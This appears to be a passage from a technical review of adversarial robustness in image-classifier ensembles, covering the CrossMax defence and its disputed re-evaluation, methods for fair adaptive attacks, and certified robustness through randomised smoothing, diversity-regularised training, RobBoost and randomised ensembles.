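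Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single prediction. It subtracts each member's highest score from all that member's scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class from that class's scores. For each class, it returns the median over the members, or the third-highest score when the members are layers. The table shows three members' raw scores for a picture of a cat, where an attacker has fooled the third:

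| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". A small change to any of the third member's scores has no effect on the CrossMax result, so that member contributes nothing to the gradient. The members that affect the result can change as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as an advantage of the rule, but it also makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack.

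They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8 levels, without adversarial training. Both figures are for three such networks combined, tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. As evidence against gradient masking, they reported that replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average in one model lowered its accuracy under attack from 58% to 39%. They would have expected a larger drop if that step had been hiding the gradient.

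### The dispute over the re-test

In November 2024, a team led by Jie Zhang reported that an adaptive attack had reduced this defence's accuracy to near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change a picture. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8-level limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. Fort measured a total change of about 31 levels after four rounds, and 20 rounds could reach 160.

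Zhang's team acknowledged the error. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the perturbation budget, left the defence with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He called this figure preliminary and concluded that the defence's robustness was "non-trivial".

The corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cites Fort's note and adds results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs, with a budget of 8 levels. Each PGD row after the first adds to the attack in the row above:

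| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| PGD, gradient also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| PGD, further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with an average while computing the attack produced one of the largest drops in accuracy. The resulting images were tested on the original defence, with CrossMax in place, so the drop shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's check couldn't show this because they attacked the version with the average but didn't test the resulting images on the full defence.

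Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022. The evaluator retrains the last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found one in only 60% of cases, so the original evaluation was too weak to support the claims based on it.

The corrected figures and Fort's result are compatible. Zhang and colleagues trained a single ResNet-152 with the public code, because the larger models behind the highest published claims weren't available. Fort attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers, and his 20% is an upper limit because a better attack might lower it. For the public version, the re-test leaves about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, with a sampling error of about 3 points. Fort was right that some robustness remained, but it was far less than originally claimed.

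The layer-by-layer results still hold despite the dispute, but they offer less protection than they seemed to. An attack on networks of one depth may leave those of other depths mostly unaffected, but an attack on the average over depths fools the whole ensemble within the same limit on perturbation size.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience, like the model, classified an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two pictures and the audience chose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in some of their own altered pictures but not in others.

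### Testing a voting defence fairly

In several of these re-tests, the evaluators found the part of the defence that blocked the gradient, left it out while computing the attack, and then tried the altered pictures on the full defence. They did this with colour reduction in feature squeezing, the vote in EMPIR, the sigmoid in the code-based ensemble, and CrossMax. An evaluator testing a voting defence should therefore attack an average of the members' outputs, as well as small majorities of the members, and use the real vote to judge whether the attack succeeded.

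Transferred attacks alone are too weak to test an ensemble defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. AutoAttack is a useful starting point, but the multi-resolution defence kept more than three times as much accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack as under the adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tune them to each defence.

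The evaluator should add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, and keep the attack's best result for each picture. If the defence uses randomness, including random tie-breaking, the attack should average its gradient over many draws. *A Curious Case* found that PGD can fail against a randomised ensemble of diverse models if it doesn't average gradients this way. When the members had only ordinary training and shared one architecture, plain PGD worked very well, because its adversarial examples fooled all of them.

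A fair test also needs results at many budgets. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when the budget, measured in Euclidean distance, changed. Voting ensembles need this test because differences between members may help only within a narrow range of budgets, as DVERGE's results suggest. Accuracy should also fall to zero once the budget is large enough, and checking this would have exposed the fault in the code-based ensemble.

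The evaluator's own code needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and use a separate program to run them through the original defence. Such a program can also measure how far each image is from its unaltered version. An attack may exceed the budget during its search as long as the final image is within it. One of their attacks, for example, starts with three times the permitted change.

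These re-tests refute specific claims about individual ensembles, and Tramèr and colleagues say the underlying ideas may still have merit. To show that voting itself helps, an evaluator would have to attack the ensemble and its best single member equally hard, compare their accuracy at the same budget, and test every member on the adversarial images computed against the ensemble.

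## What has been proved about ensembles

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the classifier's prediction for a given picture, so it also covers future attacks within that size. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that are classified correctly and have such a proof. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the best known attack.

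### Certifying a vote through its members

The simplest proof that a majority vote is robust uses certificates for the individual networks. If more than half of the members classify the picture correctly and each of those members has a certificate for it, no attack within the budget can change the vote. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that this method underestimates the vote's robustness, because an attacker has to find a single perturbation that works on several members at once.

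Suppose a majority-vote ensemble has three members whose loss gradients are at right angles, and each member is fooled once the perturbation's component along its gradient reaches 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.7 can fool any one member, so none can be certified as robust at that budget. Fooling two at once, which would change the majority, takes a perturbation of length about 0.85. The vote is therefore safe, but this can't be proved by counting certified members, because there are none.

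Combining certificates carelessly can also produce a false proof. A cascade queries its members in turn and returns the first answer that a member can certify. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* found that the usual certificate for a cascade is unsound. For example, member 1 may have no certificate for a picture, so the cascade returns member 2's certified answer, "cat". On a slightly altered copy, member 1 may certify "dog", and the cascade then answers "dog" even though member 2 still gives "cat". The cascade's certificate for the original picture is therefore invalid, although each member's certificate is valid.

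### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, can certify networks large enough for ImageNet. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs the same network on each copy and returns the most common answer. In effect, one network votes thousands of times. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other class at most p_B, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

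R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Evaluators usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and p_A = 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The evaluator has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the evaluator can only conclude that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

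The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so the defender has to use the noisy copies in deployment too. Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. At σ = 0.5, a smoothed ResNet-110 trained on noisy pictures correctly classified only 65.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Why averaging enlarges the radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, put an ensemble inside the smoothing procedure. For each noisy copy, the ensemble averages its members' raw scores and names one class. The noise makes the right class's lead over another class vary from copy to copy. Averaging k similar networks leaves the mean lead unchanged but multiplies its variance by

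(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between different members' responses to the same noise. The variance falls towards ζ times its original value as the ensemble grows, so most of the benefit comes from the first few members.

Suppose there are two classes and a single network's lead follows a normal distribution whose mean equals its standard deviation. Then p_A is 0.84, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.50. If ζ = 0.5, averaging three such networks raises the radius to 0.61 and averaging ten raises it to 0.67, but it stays below 0.71 however many are averaged. If the mean lead is negative, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent.

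On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten ResNet-110s trained on noisy images had an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 0.535 for a single network. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%. Ensembling helped less when the networks had better training. It increased the average radius by 7% for networks trained with a method that rewards consistent answers under noise, and by 3% for those trained with a method that adds adversarial training. On ImageNet, using three ResNet-50s increased the average radius from 1.022 to 1.108.

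Horváth and colleagues also compared shallow and deep members. ResNet-110 has about six times as many weights as ResNet-20, so five ResNet-20s are still smaller than one ResNet-110. These are the average certified radii on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on noisy pictures:

| Noise σ | One ResNet-20 | One ResNet-110 | Five ResNet-20s | Ten ResNet-110s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
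| 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.648 |
| 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.590 | 0.607 |

Adding ninety layers hardly changed the radius, whereas adding four more shallow networks raised it by 10% to 15%. With consistency training, the deeper network did slightly better than a single shallow one, and five ResNet-20s only matched or slightly beat the deeper network. These results are for smoothed classifiers, so they don't show whether adversarially trained ensembles would also beat one deeper network of the same size.

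The combination rule made little difference. With ten ResNet-110s and σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.541 for averaged raw scores, 0.540 for averaged probabilities and 0.529 for a majority vote. Weights learned on separate images gave 0.538, slightly worse than equal weights. Majority voting also performed worst with consistency training. A vote discards how far each network's top class leads the others, so it probably averages out the noise less effectively.

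Combining networks trained with different methods helped less. An ensemble of three such networks had an average radius of 0.567, compared with 0.546 for its best member. Removing the weakest member raised the ensemble's average radius to 0.572.

### Gradients, margins and smoothness

Horváth and colleagues relied on random differences between members. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021; a different team from DVERGE's) worked out which differences a certificate needs. Their proofs concern the ensemble's prediction, unlike those in the TRS paper, which bound transfer between two networks.

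Let m be the ensemble's margin, the weighted average of the right class's lead in probability over some wrong class, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the picture. The weights add up to 1. Every member is β-smooth, so its gradient can't change faster than β allows. The ensemble is then certain to keep its answer within a distance r if, for every wrong class,

r · ‖g‖ + β · r² ≤ m

The first term is the most the margin can fall if its slope stays constant, and the second allows for changes in the slope. The ensemble can be robust within r only if the same inequality holds with a minus sign before β · r². If this weaker inequality holds but the original doesn't, the theorem doesn't determine whether the ensemble is robust within r.

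Take two equally weighted members, each with a margin of 0.6, a margin gradient of length 1 and β = 0.1:

| Angle between the gradients | Certain to be robust up to | Certain not to be robust beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Making the members' gradients point in more different directions shortens their average, which enlarges the radius. Yang and colleagues call diverse gradients and large margins sufficient and necessary for a certifiably robust ensemble. This is a loose summary because the theorem's gradient condition involves only the length of the average gradient. Identical members with small gradients would also meet that condition, although the researchers warn that small gradients limit what a network can learn.

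Ordinary networks have no useful smoothness bound β. Averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the result β-smooth, with β = 2/σ². At σ = 0.5, β is 8, and the term β · r² alone reaches 1, the largest possible margin, at r = 0.35, so the theorem can't certify anything beyond that distance. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design the training, and compute the certificates by randomised smoothing of the whole ensemble.

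Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), works on pairs of members that both classify a noisy picture correctly. One penalty is the length of the sum of the two margin gradients, so it falls if the gradients turn apart or shrink. The other falls as the margins grow. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ResNet-110s:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
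|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: one network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise: three networks | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise: three networks with DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Noise and adversarial: one network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Noise and adversarial: three networks | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Noise and adversarial: three networks with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

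Yang and colleagues say that plain averaging usually gains less than 2 points, but with noise training the gain reached 6 points at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. That fits the gains Horváth and colleagues measured. DRT adds most at large radii, where the gradient penalty contributes more than the margin penalty.

How well the members are trained matters about as much as DRT. At a radius of 1.5, Horváth and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 28.0% with a single ResNet-110 trained on noise and adversarial examples, compared with 21.9% in Yang and colleagues' table, a difference as large as the gain from DRT. On ImageNet, DRT with noise training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 21.6% to 24.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 58.2% to 52.2%.

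Yang and colleagues also tested a rule that always follows the most confident member. In their analysis, averaging is more robust if adversarial examples rarely transfer between members, and following the most confident member is better if they often do. On CIFAR-10 the two rules scored within half a point of each other.

### Weights chosen by provable margin

Instead of weighting members by their accuracy on ordinary pictures, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights by what they can prove about altered ones. Their method, RobBoost, starts from a straight-line lower bound on each member's margin. If every pixel value can change by at most ε, the weighted ensemble's margin is at least

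M = Σₜ αₜcₜ − ε · ‖Σₜ αₜLₜ‖₁

where αₜ is the weight of member t, cₜ is the height of its bound at the unaltered picture, Lₜ holds the bound's slopes for each pixel value, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. If M is positive for every wrong class, the picture has a certificate, and this one doesn't depend on random sampling.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two members both have c = 0.3, with slopes (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Each alone has M = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so neither has a certificate. With equal weights the slopes average to (1, 1) and M = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which certifies the ensemble.

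Unequal weights help when one member is much steeper. If member A has c = 1.0 and slopes (8, 8), and member B has c = 0.4 and slopes (1, 1), equal weights give M = −0.2. The ensemble is certified only if B has more than 75% of the weight. If A is also more accurate on ordinary pictures, weighting by accuracy gives A more weight, which lowers M. Choosing weights by provable margin also avoids the problem that the best weights depend on the attacker's source network, since the bound covers every perturbation within the budget.

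Zhang and colleagues tested RobBoost on pools of 12 small MNIST networks and 11 small CIFAR-10 networks of varied design, all trained for certification. It raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points over equal weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 50.5% with a budget of 2 levels, and from 25.5% to 25.7% with 8 levels. The CIFAR-10 networks it kept were together about 40% smaller than the full pool, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out weak members. With five CIFAR-10 networks of one design, RobBoost chose nearly equal weights and did not improve certified accuracy.

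At 8 levels, the RobBoost ensemble kept 30.9% accuracy under PGD, so its true robust accuracy should lie between about 26% and 31%. The upper figure is rough because the PGD tests seem to have used only 256 pictures (all the reported PGD error rates are multiples of 1/256), which gives a standard error of about 3 points.

### Choosing one member at random

A randomised ensemble answers each query with one member drawn at random instead of combining the members' outputs, so a query takes only as much computation as running a single network. The attacker has to choose a perturbation before knowing which member will answer.

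Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. They prove for two classes that, if the attacker is penalised even slightly for altering pictures, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best response to the other. They also prove that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the figures were 53% and 35%.

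Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) dispute such gains in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They argue that testing randomised ensembles with adaptive PGD gives a false sense of security, and they introduce an attack, ARC, that succeeds in cases where PGD fails. Randomised ensembles were more vulnerable to ARC than single adversarially trained networks.

PGD can make an ensemble look more accurate under attack than it is. In a small example, two members have loss gradients of length 1 at right angles, the attacker can move the image a distance of 1, and each member fails once its loss rises by 0.8. A step along the average gradient raises both losses by 0.71 and fools neither member, so the ensemble appears 100% accurate. A step along one member's gradient fools that member, so the true accuracy is 50%.

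In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the same two researchers take a more favourable view of randomized ensembles. They derive the limits of these ensembles, necessary and sufficient conditions for them to help, and the best probabilities for drawing each member. They also propose a boosting method for training the ensembles.

For two members drawn with equal probability, it is easy to work out when randomising helps:

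| What the attacker can do within the budget | Share of pictures | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fool neither member | 30% | 100% |
| Fool only member 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Fool only member 2 | 5% | 50% |
| Fool either member, but not both at once | 20% | 50% |
| Fool both at once | 35% | 0% |

Under attack, member 1 alone is right on 35% of these pictures, member 2 alone on 40%, and the random choice on 47.5%. The random choice is more accurate than the better member whenever the share of pictures in the fourth row exceeds the difference between the shares in the second and third. If the fourth row were only 2% and the last 53%, the random choice would be right on 38.5%, fewer than member 2. Accuracy changes linearly on either side of equal probabilities, so the best plan with two members is always to draw them with equal probability or to use only one.

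Whether a majority vote or a randomly chosen member resists attack better depends on how many members the attacker can fool at once. With three members and two classes, if the attacker can fool any one member but no two at once, the vote is always right and a randomly chosen member is right two times in three. If the attacker can fool any two members but not all three, the vote is always wrong and a randomly chosen member is right one time in three.

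### Proven radii, tested budgets and cost

Smoothing certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean length, while most attacks on ensembles limit the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by ε gives a length of 55.4ε. A certificate with at least this radius therefore covers every attack that changes each value by at most ε. The radius is 0.55 for ε = 0.01 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255.

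At ε = 0.01, certified accuracy is close to the accuracy measured under attack. An ensemble of three adversarially trained DRT networks had a certified accuracy of 50.5% at a radius of 0.75, which more than covers this budget. The best ensemble trained only for diversity, which averaged the probabilities of eight DVERGE members, kept 55.6% accuracy under MORA, though a stronger attack might lower that.

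The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wider at 8 levels. The same DRT ensemble had 24.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, close to RobBoost's 25.7%, whereas eight adversarially trained networks kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD. The adversarially trained networks may well be more robust than the certified ones, but nobody has proved it.

On ImageNet, certificates cover much smaller changes than transfer experiments allow. Horváth and colleagues' best ensemble certified 18.8% of pictures at a radius of 3.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, alters each value by 2.3 levels. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of 15 levels per value when they compared shallow and deep source networks.

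Smoothing an ensemble also takes a lot of computation. With ten members and 100,000 noisy copies, each picture requires a million network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures on one graphics card in 4.1 hours for a single ResNet-110 and 41 hours for an ensemble of ten, so the ensemble took about five minutes per picture. On ImageNet, with two cards, certification took 8.75 hours for one ResNet-50 and 26 hours for three.

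Giving a single network the same computation helps less. With a million noisy copies instead of 100,000, one noise-trained ResNet-110 had an average radius of 0.552, compared with 0.648 for the ensemble of ten. With consistency training the averages were almost equal (0.752 and 0.756), mainly because the extra copies make it possible to certify larger radii than any classifier can with 100,000. The ensemble still certified more pictures at every radius up to 1.75.

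Horváth and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways. If the defender needs a certificate only for one preset radius, the procedure can start with 100 noisy copies and continue only if the result is unclear. The ensemble can also skip its remaining members if the first five agree. Together, these changes made certifying the ten-network ensemble 10 to 67 times as fast with no loss of certified accuracy, so it took no longer than the standard procedure takes for one network.
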